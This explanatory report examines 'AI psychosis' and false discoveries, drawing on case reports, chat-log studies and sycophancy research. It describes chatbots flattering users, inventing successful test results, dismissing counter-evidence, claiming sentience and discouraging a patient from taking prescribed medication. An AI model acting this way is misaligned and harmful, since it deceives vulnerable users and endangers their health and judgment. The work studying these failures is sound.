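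The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each of them had about 150 people in mind, or 623,400 in total, which gives one case per 8,000 people. He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year. To test the method, he also asked how many of the same people were identical twins or were called Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates. This shows that respondents can count their friends, but not that they can recognise psychosis in them, which is much harder than knowing a friend's name.

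Sixty descriptions seemed relevant and were clear enough to classify. In 19 of them, the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 the person had some other risk factor, such as drug use or PTSD. In six, the respondent mentioned no risk factor and the person now seemed fully psychotic. Alexander's strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year is based on those six second-hand descriptions.

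The other 16 had become "somewhat crackpottish" while remaining mostly normal. False breakthroughs would most likely fall in this group, but it also includes people who took up crystals or thought their AI had woken up. Sixteen of 60 cases would be roughly one person in 30,000 a year, and an unknown share of those would be false breakthroughs. The survey also includes only people whose friends noticed something strange, so it would miss Marta in the mildest version of her story, where she finds Fermat's method and sulks for a week.

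There is also no count from before chatbots to compare with. Alexander has a relative, a retired businessman with no sign of mental illness, who has an alternative theory of evolution based on quantum mechanics. He had the theory before he used a chatbot, which has only made it easier to research and write about. Alexander thinks there must be millions of people like this relative. Some cases that appear new may therefore be old theories that chatbots have helped people make public.

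### Drugs, lost sleep and earlier illness

Published case reports contain medical details that surveys and news stories often lack. They also show that a single case can have many possible causes.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a liquid psilocybin preparation, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it.

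The man gave his doctors a transcript in which ChatGPT told him "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it said he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". When he asked what mania was, it said that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. Jacob Irwin had received much the same reassurance. ChatGPT did give the man some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. But it also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that emergency department doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and told them that a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

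Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he took olanzapine and sleeping pills, had psychological treatment and followed a care plan that included the words "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. Because so many things changed at once, we can't tell from his improvement what ChatGPT had contributed. He later stopped the olanzapine against medical advice and still recovered. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his illness and that any contribution from ChatGPT is speculative. The evidence that ChatGPT interfered with his treatment is much stronger, because he cited its advice as a reason for refusing the medicine.

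*You're Not Crazy*, by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old medical professional in California who first used GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call. Among other things, she asked it to help find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. After another sleepless night with the chatbot, she came to believe that she could communicate with him. She had never had psychosis or mania, and she understood how language models work. But she had a history of depression and anxiety, and she took a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Stimulants and lost sleep can each contribute to psychosis.

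According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, her doctors think the case shows that people with no history of psychosis can become delusional during immersive chatbot use. They are right, but people with no history of psychosis can still have risk factors. Drugs were also involved in *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025), a report from New Hampshire of AI psychosis alongside substance-induced psychosis. Neither drugs nor lost sleep explains the case of the Danish man who wanted to protect Europe from tariffs, though he was under severe family stress.

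### Trigger, amplifier or subject matter

Psychosis often begins when a vulnerable person goes through something stressful, such as a breakup, a bereavement or a first experience with a strong drug. The University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* raises the possibility that an intense relationship with a chatbot is another such trigger. If so, some people who fell ill would have stayed well without that relationship.

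Other psychiatrists think that chatbots mostly worsen an illness already under way. Keith Sakata in San Francisco has treated 12 inpatients whose psychotic episodes followed obsessive chatbot use. Many had other risk factors, including mental illness, drug use, pregnancy or infection. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, he says that "A.I. isn't causing psychosis" but is making it faster and more severe. He compares chatbots to cigarettes, which don't give every smoker lung cancer but raise the risk. But cigarettes do cause lung cancer. Something can cause an illness even if its effect depends on a vulnerability, so part of this disagreement is about what "cause" means.

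Chatbots may also merely supply the subject matter of a delusion that would have developed anyway. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI without any recorded chatbot use fit this account well, since they could have got the theme from the news. Heavy chatbot use could also itself be a symptom. Karthik Sarma, one of the doctors who reported the California case, has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers when manic. He says in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that the showers are an early sign of the mania and don't cause it, and that chatbot use may sometimes work the same way.

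These accounts can be true of different patients, or of one patient at different times. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose a cycle in which a vulnerable person uses a chatbot heavily, the chatbot validates their odd ideas, and they become more convinced and use it more. They find it equally plausible that the vulnerability drives the heavy use. Alexander compares the process to the way sleep loss and mania worsen each other. A delusion might excite someone so much that they stop sleeping, which might then deepen the delusion.

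The evidence best fits the view that chatbots worsen psychosis. The Vanderbilt raters chose this explanation for nearly two-thirds of their cases, and in the British case ChatGPT's advice directly concerned treatment. But the raters worked from notes that weren't written for this purpose. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

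There is better evidence that chatbots cause false beliefs than that they cause mental illness. Brooks believed he had broken encryption largely because ChatGPT reported successful tests that had never happened. His transcript shows where the belief came from, but it can't establish whether he was ill.

### The wave that never came

The Harvard Gazette reports that Torous expected a surge of patients at his clinic when he began reading about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came. He is comfortable saying that chatbots are very rarely the catalyst. He thinks press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical context. He also complains that any case involving AI now gets the label, which makes it harder to notice the people for whom it may be accurate.

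Most of his colleagues seem to share the complaint about the label without dismissing the problem. In an early 2026 survey of Society of Digital Psychiatry members, 62% of respondents called the idea of AI psychosis "misleading, but concerning", and 8.5% called it "overblown". A third answered yes when asked whether they had treated cases in which chatbots influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. But JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes the same answers as encounters with people using AI "for mental-health purposes", which is much broader, so it is unclear what that figure measures.

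The absence of a wave of new cases is good evidence against a large rise in psychosis, but it can't rule out a small one. Suppose Alexander's strict estimate is right and chatbots add one case per 100,000 people a year to the usual 27. A clinic that normally sees 100 new patients with psychosis a year would then see about four more. Chance alone can easily change that number by ten from one year to the next, so no psychiatrist would notice the increase. Yet the same rate among 800 million users would mean 8,000 additional cases a year.

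Clinics also miss people who never seek care. Brooks spent three weeks in a delusional spiral without going to a hospital. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, sometimes after disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people. Counts of emergencies would miss anyone who stopped drifting before reaching a crisis.

### What would settle it

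The three accounts predict different results for people who start with the same risk of psychosis.

| If chatbots mainly... | Heavy users would have... | A chatbot that challenged delusions would lead to... |
|---|---|---|
| trigger new illness | more first episodes | fewer first episodes |
| worsen illness under way | earlier, longer or more severe episodes | milder or shorter episodes |
| supply the content | more delusions about AI, but no more illness | different delusions, but the same illness |

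Testing the middle column would require a cohort study, which follows people over time, starting before anyone falls ill. Researchers would first record family history, drug use, sleep and any early symptoms, then collect chat logs and repeat the measurements. This would show whether heavy chatbot use came before or after the first symptoms. But only about 27 in 100,000 ordinary participants would fall ill each year, so the study would need to recruit many people at high risk.

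Researchers at UCSF and Stanford have started a smaller study, inviting psychiatric patients to share their chat logs and comparing the logs with what they know about the patients' mental health. The dates in the logs could help show whether symptoms began before or after the conversations. But studying only patients can't show how many people had similar conversations and stayed well.

The right-hand column requires an experiment. Østergaard has proposed controlled trials of how different chatbot behaviours affect patients' symptoms. Giving vulnerable people a more flattering chatbot to see who became psychotic would be unethical, but researchers could randomly assign participants to either the standard chatbot or a version that challenges unlikely claims. Both groups would need medical monitoring. To count false breakthroughs as well, researchers would have to ask participants whether they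 believed they had made a discovery and have an expert in the subject check any claims.

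## What do the chat logs show?

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence of how a spiral develops comes from chat logs, which preserve conversations word for word and in order.

In March 2026, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere released *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a study of logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They analysed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One person supplied almost a third of the messages, so the researchers averaged the study's main percentages across users to keep that person from dominating them.

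The 19 participants are a severe group. One died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, although Jared Moore, who led the study, called conversations about self-harm and violence "edge cases" within the group, according to Futurism.

### How a language model labelled the messages

Moore and colleagues used a language model to classify 391,562 messages because there were too many for people to read carefully. They wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a claim that the user's idea has historic importance or an attempt to explain away evidence against it. The model scored how strongly each message matched each code, using the three previous messages as context. Scores above a cut-off counted as a match.

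To check the model's labels, the researchers drew 20 messages for each code, 560 in all. The model had flagged half of them, and the rest were chosen at random. Three of the researchers labelled each message without seeing the model's label. The model's label matched the majority's 78% of the time.

That agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because two raters will often agree by luck. Given how often the model and the humans each said yes, chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance. The model's agreement with the humans was 29 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 51, which gives a kappa of .566. Kappa among the humans was .613, so they often disagreed too. These values are respectable for such subjective judgements, but a different team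 could have reached noticeably different counts.

The model also tended to flag too many messages. It flagged 116 that the human majority rejected and missed only 8 that the majority accepted. Among the 280 random messages, the model flagged 49 and the humans flagged 25. Many of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high.

### Theories and praise

Nine of the 19 logs contained new pseudoscientific theories. One user believed they had found a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics. A third had ideas for inventions, including "Hair as Consciousness Antenna". The chatbot's supposed sentience was a main theme in nine logs, only two of which also contained new theories.

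Some of the theories started with something the chatbot said. In one log, the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, which led the user to conclude that they had invented a way to see into the future. The user decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. In another, a user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot came up with a "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together.

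On average, 65% of a chatbot's messages praised or encouraged the user, and 37.5% described the user or ideas in the chat as having grand significance. For example, one chatbot called a user's idea "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In 3.6% of messages, the chatbot claimed that other people admired the user or soon would.

Moore and colleagues classified more than 70% of all the chatbot messages as sycophantic. A figure of more than 80% has also appeared in the paper, but the summary published with the conference version gives the lower one. Both figures include messages that merely restate what the user said, which a good doctor also does, so they don't mean that 70% of messages were flattery.

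The 37.5% figure matters most for false breakthroughs, but it is one of the least reliable. In the check, the model flagged 13 messages for grand significance, and the human majority agreed with 4 of them. If that ratio held throughout, the true share would be about 12%. But 13 messages are far too few for a proper correction, and the human raters hardly agreed with one another on this code. In one disputed message, a chatbot told a user that their painting expressed "infinite potential". Two of the three raters didn't count this as grand significance, and Moore and colleagues think those two were wrong. Even 12% would be a lot, because users would read in about one in eight replies that they or their ideas mattered to history.

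### What happened to counter-evidence

The study has a code for messages in which the chatbot explains away evidence against the story it and the user are telling. In the paper's example, the first run of a method failed to produce a factor. The chatbot replied that this didn't make the idea wrong, because they were "still in Phase 1 of physical verification". Marta's chatbot similarly blamed her failed test on rounding errors.

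Another user, who had been discussing AI sentience, showed the chatbot contrary articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that the user was in "danger" for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

The model classified 2.7% of chatbot messages as such dismissals. That share would be low in any case, because most messages in a conversation don't involve counter-evidence. The study doesn't measure how often the chatbot dismissed evidence when the user brought some, which would be more useful to know. The code also did badly in the check, where the three human raters never all agreed that a message fitted it.

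Moore has read many of the transcripts, and in Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) he lists "dismissing counterevidence" as a common chatbot behavior. His reading is probably better evidence on this point than the count, though it doesn't establish how often chatbots do this.

### What came before the longest conversations

Moore and colleagues also counted how many messages followed different kinds of message, comparing those at the same relative position in a conversation, such as halfway through. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, claimed abilities it didn't have, or ascribed grand significance to the user.

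The analysis compares messages from different people, so it doesn't establish that flattery kept them typing. People who flirt with a chatbot may also tend to have thousand-message conversations, and someone already convinced of a discovery may both draw grand statements from the chatbot and have more to say.

### Who was leading whom?

A user might have ended up with the same beliefs whatever the chatbot did, and the chatbot might only have echoed them. The model labeled 28.6% of chatbot messages and 15.3% of user messages as endorsing a delusion, but these rates don't show who was influencing whom. Chatbots also tend to write longer messages (ChatGPT wrote over ten times as many words as Allan Brooks did), which leaves more room for an endorsement.

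In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of messages in the same 19 logs to study how delusions carry over from one message to later ones. They labeled each message "yes" or "no" for whether it endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, each "yes" makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with each turn. The user's and the chatbot's messages can each affect both the user's and the chatbot's later messages, which makes four pathways. The effects add up, so a new "yes" adds to whatever remains of the earlier ones.

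For the user's messages, the equation is:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = *a* + *b*₁*z*₁ + *b*₂*z*₂

Here *a* is the user's baseline, *z*₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's messages, *z*₂ is the accumulated influence of the user's own earlier messages, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the weights on *z*₁ and *z*₂. The equation uses the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that a message endorses a delusion divided by the probability that it doesn't. At each turn, the new *z* equals e^(−λ) times the sum of the old *z* and any new endorsements, so influence fades faster when λ is larger. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. Mehta and colleagues then chose the parameter values that made the labels in the real logs most likely.

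The table shows what those values imply for an average participant. Each number is the factor by which one delusional message multiplies the odds that a later message endorses a delusion, counting only the turns of whoever is being influenced.

| Influence | Next turn | Second turn | Third turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 3.51 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
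| User on self | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.53 | 1.27 |
| Chatbot on itself | 2.60 | 2.07 | 1.74 | 1.38 |

The user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but this effect has almost vanished two replies later. The chatbot's effect on the user starts smaller and fades more slowly, though by the third turn it raises the odds by only 10%. It matters mainly because chatbots endorsed delusions so often that the effects added up. Averaged over whole conversations, the chatbot's effect on the user was somewhat larger than the user's on the chatbot, but the margins of error overlap.

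The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest. It roughly tripled the odds on average across all the chatbots' messages, while the other three pathways raised them by a quarter to a half. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, it multiplied the odds by more than seven.

This fits how chatbots work, since their earlier replies stay in the context. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the user pushes it. If they are right, a chatbot that usually avoids bad answers may still be dangerous if it can't recover after giving one. They recommend testing for recovery, which few existing tests do. This persistence may also help explain why Brooks's repeated requests for a reality check failed, since he made each one in a conversation already full of ChatGPT's praise.

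### Why this is not an experiment

Mehta and colleagues tested whether chatbots influenced users at all by refitting the model without that influence. The model then fit much worse. The usual measure of the difference was 2,988, while chance alone would produce about 3. So the chatbot's messages helped predict what the user would write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

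Statisticians call this Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger, but it isn't causation in the ordinary sense. A falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it, because low air pressure causes both. An experiment would avoid this problem, but Mehta and colleagues ruled one out as unethical.

A user's unstated belief could be a hidden common cause of the chatbot's delusional messages in a conversation. Suppose a man who is sure of his theory asks a chatbot to draft ten letters to ten security agencies. His requests may not state his belief, so they count as "no", but each letter endorses the theory and counts as "yes". The statistical model would attribute the delusional letters to the influence of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, even though the man's belief was a major cause.

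The labels could create a similar illusion. The language model's input for each label included the three preceding messages, so an obviously delusional message might have made the model more likely to flag the next three. The statistical model treats every label as correct. It also resets all four influences to zero when a new conversation starts, although cross-chat memory can carry a theory from one chat into the next.

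The study is decent evidence that these chatbots did more than echo their users. Its finding that the chatbots' own earlier replies mattered most is plausible, but users' unstated beliefs could account for some of the effect. The study covers only chatbots' endorsements, so it doesn't show what would have happened if a chatbot had disagreed.

### OpenAI's own classifiers

A company could label conversations this way as they happen, and OpenAI already had suitable tools. In March 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab released classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories, for studying ChatGPT users' emotional well-being. OpenAI called the work a first step and did not commit to using the classifiers in its product.

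Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the Brooks transcript, ran some of these tools on it. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in one sample of 200 showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, quotes Adler as writing that if anyone at OpenAI had been using the tools, "the concerning signs were there".

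Adler, a critic of the industry, left OpenAI in January 2025 with a public warning that AI companies were racing ahead without adequate safety measures (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI built the classifiers, so his views can't have shaped what they detect. The sample size is a bigger limitation, because 200 messages are a small part of the conversation and the percentages may not hold for the rest.

A score of 85% is also hard to interpret, because a classifier for agreement doesn't measure whether the user is right. A student who works correctly through a set of algebra exercises might get nearly as much agreement from ChatGPT as Brooks did. An alarm set at 85% would be useful only if few harmless conversations set it off, and one transcript isn't enough to estimate how many would.

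### The missing comparison group

The Stanford studies have the same problem on a larger scale. All 19 people are in the sample because something went wrong, and the researchers had no logs from people for whom nothing did. So we can't tell which features of these conversations are typical of spirals and which of long conversations with a chatbot. Moore and colleagues accept this and say nobody should use their codes to sort delusional logs from ordinary ones.

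Recruitment also limits what the logs can show about false breakthroughs in particular. Most participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group that someone who still believes in their new physics and is grateful for the chatbot's help would have little reason to join. The logs therefore come mostly from people who eventually saw their conversations as harmful, and people who never reach that view may have had different conversations.

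The study also can't distinguish delusion from ordinary error. Its code for delusional content covers impossible or extremely implausible beliefs, so it would include a faster-than-light engine but could easily miss Marta's factoring method, which is mathematically sound but not new. The code also doesn't measure how firmly someone holds a belief, and the researchers had no diagnoses to compare it with.

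Interviews can reveal some of what happened away from the screen. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had lost touch with reality after using chatbots. Such accounts depend on people's memories of a time when they were confused.

Most of the evidence also comes from one model, GPT-4o, which wrote 81% of the messages whose model is known. GPT-5 wrote 11.8%. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 messages too, but didn't have enough data to say whether GPT-5 was better or worse.

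A comparison group would matter most for judging the role of praise. If most GPT-4o users got replies calling their ideas profound, then praise alone can't explain why these 19 people spiralled while millions of others ignored it or enjoyed it. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same labels to equally long logs from people who discussed physics or number theory with the same model and came to no harm. OpenAI could find such conversations much more easily than a support group could.

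## Why do chatbots agree with their users, and what does agreement do to people's confidence?

The chatbots in the Stanford logs praised or encouraged users in about two-thirds of their replies. Much of this comes from training, in which companies reward models for replies that people like. Experiments show that agreeable replies can make people more certain, but most participants were discussing quarrels or politics. Few studies test situations close to a supposed discovery.

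### How ratings reward agreement

After a language model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it on examples of good replies and then on people's preferences, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second program, the preference model, learns from these choices to score replies. The preference model then scores many of the chatbot's replies, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

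A rater who doesn't know the subject may pick a confident, friendly reply over a correct one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 label the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and calculated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But the raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

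Training can turn a small bias like this into a large one, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. In the standard model of preferences, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If raters choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time, its score is 0.24 higher. Suppose, for simplicity, that all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies get another. Training then changes the odds that the chatbot agrees with a false claim as follows:

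new odds = old odds × e^(β × score difference)

β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the untrained model agrees 30% of the time, then with the same rater bias, gentle training (β = 1) raises this to 35% and hard training (β = 10) to 83%.

If a model almost never agrees with false claims, training has little agreement to amplify. A model that starts by agreeing one time in a thousand ends up agreeing only about one time in ninety after the hard training. This may help explain why a chatbot can be reliable about the capital of France but unreliable about a new theory of numbers, for which it has no textbook answer to repeat.

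Real training also rewards correct answers, so its effect on sycophancy is mixed. When Sharma and colleagues selected replies more and more strictly with the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

The best-known failure of this kind began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o that turned out to flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

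OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thinks an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI scores replies on several things, including whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

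Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Users' approval was a weak safeguard, because it had also pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

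Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May, a week after OpenAI withdrew the update, so the update can't explain his case. The flattery in his transcript came from a version that OpenAI considered more balanced.

### Causes other than ratings

Some sycophancy exists before anyone rates a model's replies. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of freely available models from different stages of training. They gave each version multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the line changed the probability it gave each answer.

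Even the models that had only learned to predict text moved towards the suggested answer, and they moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from someone who was usually wrong. But these models mostly kept their answers when the user objected afterwards. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often. If the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained versions gave up answers they had strongly favoured almost as readily as ones they had barely favoured. The models were much smaller than leading commercial chatbots, so the details may differ in those chatbots.

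A friendly style can also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then trained five models on them. The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and it was also wider than average when the user sounded sad.

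Training three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies had no such effect, so the extra errors probably came from the warmth. Nobody had rated the replies or rewarded agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and avoiding contradiction tend to occur together in the human writing that models learn from.

### Four kinds of agreement

"Sycophancy" covers several behaviours, which can mislead someone with a supposed discovery in different ways. The table applies four of them to the case of Marta, the engineer who rediscovered Fermat's factoring method.

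| Kind | What it might look like | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a false premise | Marta asks which encryption her fast method will break first, and the chatbot names one | Chatbots analysed poems under the wrong poet's name when the user supplied it, although they knew the right one |
| Praising the work | The chatbot reviews her proof more favourably because she says it is hers | Feedback on the same text became more positive when users said they had written it or liked it |
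| Giving way under pushback | The chatbot recognises Fermat's method, she says hers is different, and it apologises | Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged |
| Inventing supporting results | The chatbot reports that her program has factored the test number, though nothing has run | ChatGPT reported successful tests to Brooks that had never happened |

The evidence in the first three rows comes from Sharma and colleagues, who tested five models from 2023, all now obsolete. An invented result is a hallucination, and it is also sycophancy if it favours what the user hopes for. A made-up report that Marta's test had failed would therefore be only a hallucination.

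Praise is probably the easiest of the four to notice. If the chatbot just works on the next step of a false theory, its reply may contain no compliment.

Different kinds of sycophancy may also need different remedies. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed types, which don't correspond exactly to the four above. A program that read only the replies identified the type correctly 57.8% of the time, but patterns of activity inside the model separated the types perfectly. Training a model to stop giving excessive praise might therefore leave other forms of sycophancy intact.

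### Being right in a quarrel

The largest experiments on how sycophancy affects people concern personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 leading models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the user's conduct 49% more often than humans did. On a set of Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

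Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. People whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot disapproved. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, trusted their chatbot more, and were more inclined to use it again.

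In the other two experiments, people read a reply to an imaginary conflict. Praise in the reply affected their judgement by about the same amount whether the reply sounded friendly or mechanical, and whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

The comparison chatbot's replies in these experiments criticized what people had done, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. It is also unclear how far the results apply to discoveries. Whether someone behaved badly in a quarrel is partly a matter of opinion, whereas Marta's method can be tested by checking whether it factors the number.

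### Certainty about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured certainty directly in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. After a short conversation about a political topic such as gun control, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate their own intelligence and empathy higher relative to the average person's.

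The chatbot's one-sided choice of facts made people more certain, not its compliments. Its validation made the conversation more enjoyable. People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so users' judgments are a poor measure of whether a chatbot is fair.

### Technical and factual beliefs

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues studied beliefs that have right answers. They asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that supported their mistaken ideas and one with a chatbot that corrected them. The students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot, compared with 4.8% with the supportive one. The 4.8% was not significantly different from no improvement.

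The students also rated how sure they were of 12 statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change how many statements they judged correctly, but it lowered their score on a measure that rewards confidence in correct beliefs and penalises confidence in wrong ones. In interviews, 71% said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots.

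The sample was small and the results varied a lot from student to student. Another program, which had seen the answers, also told both chatbots which of the student's ideas were probably wrong. An ordinary chatbot that didn't flatter its users would have to find these mistakes itself.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a false breakthrough, a game in which 557 people tried to guess a rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Each person saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then supplied another set that was supposed to fit the rule, and the person guessed again, for three rounds in all.

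Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, because that set fits both their guess and the real rule. The set 2, 8, 14 would show that their guess is wrong. Batista and Griffiths varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only to run the game | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Choose examples that fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
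| Choose examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Use a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth version was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. That rate is low, but no lower than the ordinary chatbot's. As in the political experiments, the choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than flattery.

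Most of the difference in confidence arose because random numbers made people doubt their guesses. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence only slightly, but nearly all of its users were wrong and should have become less confident. One weakness is that 16% of the people who got random numbers gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. The game was also abstract, with nothing at stake.

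The same thing could easily happen to Marta. If her chatbot suggests testing the method on 10,403, which is 101 × 103, the method will work at once because the factors are close together. A hundred more examples like that would all give true results without revealing the problem.

All of these conversations were short. Batista and Griffiths' study took the typical participant about five minutes, and Bo and colleagues allowed 10 to 15 minutes for each program. The experiments show that agreement can make ordinary people overconfident, but they don't show whether it can produce a delusion or what happens after three weeks of conversation. The effect might build up, or people might get tired of the praise.

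### The amplification spiral

Psychiatrists have proposed that sycophancy becomes more dangerous when combined with other features of chatbots. In the "amplification spiral" framework of Augustin and colleagues, these are linguistic alignment and hyperpersonalized generation, which mirror the user's wording and ideas. The name comes from people who had been through such episodes.

Suppose Marta calls her method "prime folding". The chatbot adopts the phrase, and after a few days it sounds like an established technical term. The chatbot then connects the method to her engineering career and to a problem she mentioned last week, which makes the theory feel personally meaningful. Its praise encourages her to write more, which gives it more of her words and ideas to use. The chatbot will keep going long after a human listener would have tired or changed the subject.

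Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, in which the model adapted its language strongly to the user's first message, while users gradually moved towards the model's way of writing. They also cite a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found that users built on beliefs the chatbot had validated and rarely used the chatbot to test those beliefs against reality. That study identified sycophantic validation as the main way the chatbot distorted users' view of reality, followed by false precision, meaning exact-sounding answers to questions nobody can answer.

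Cross-chat memory could carry the process from one conversation to the next, though the evidence is thin. In its account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes worsens the effects of sycophancy, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

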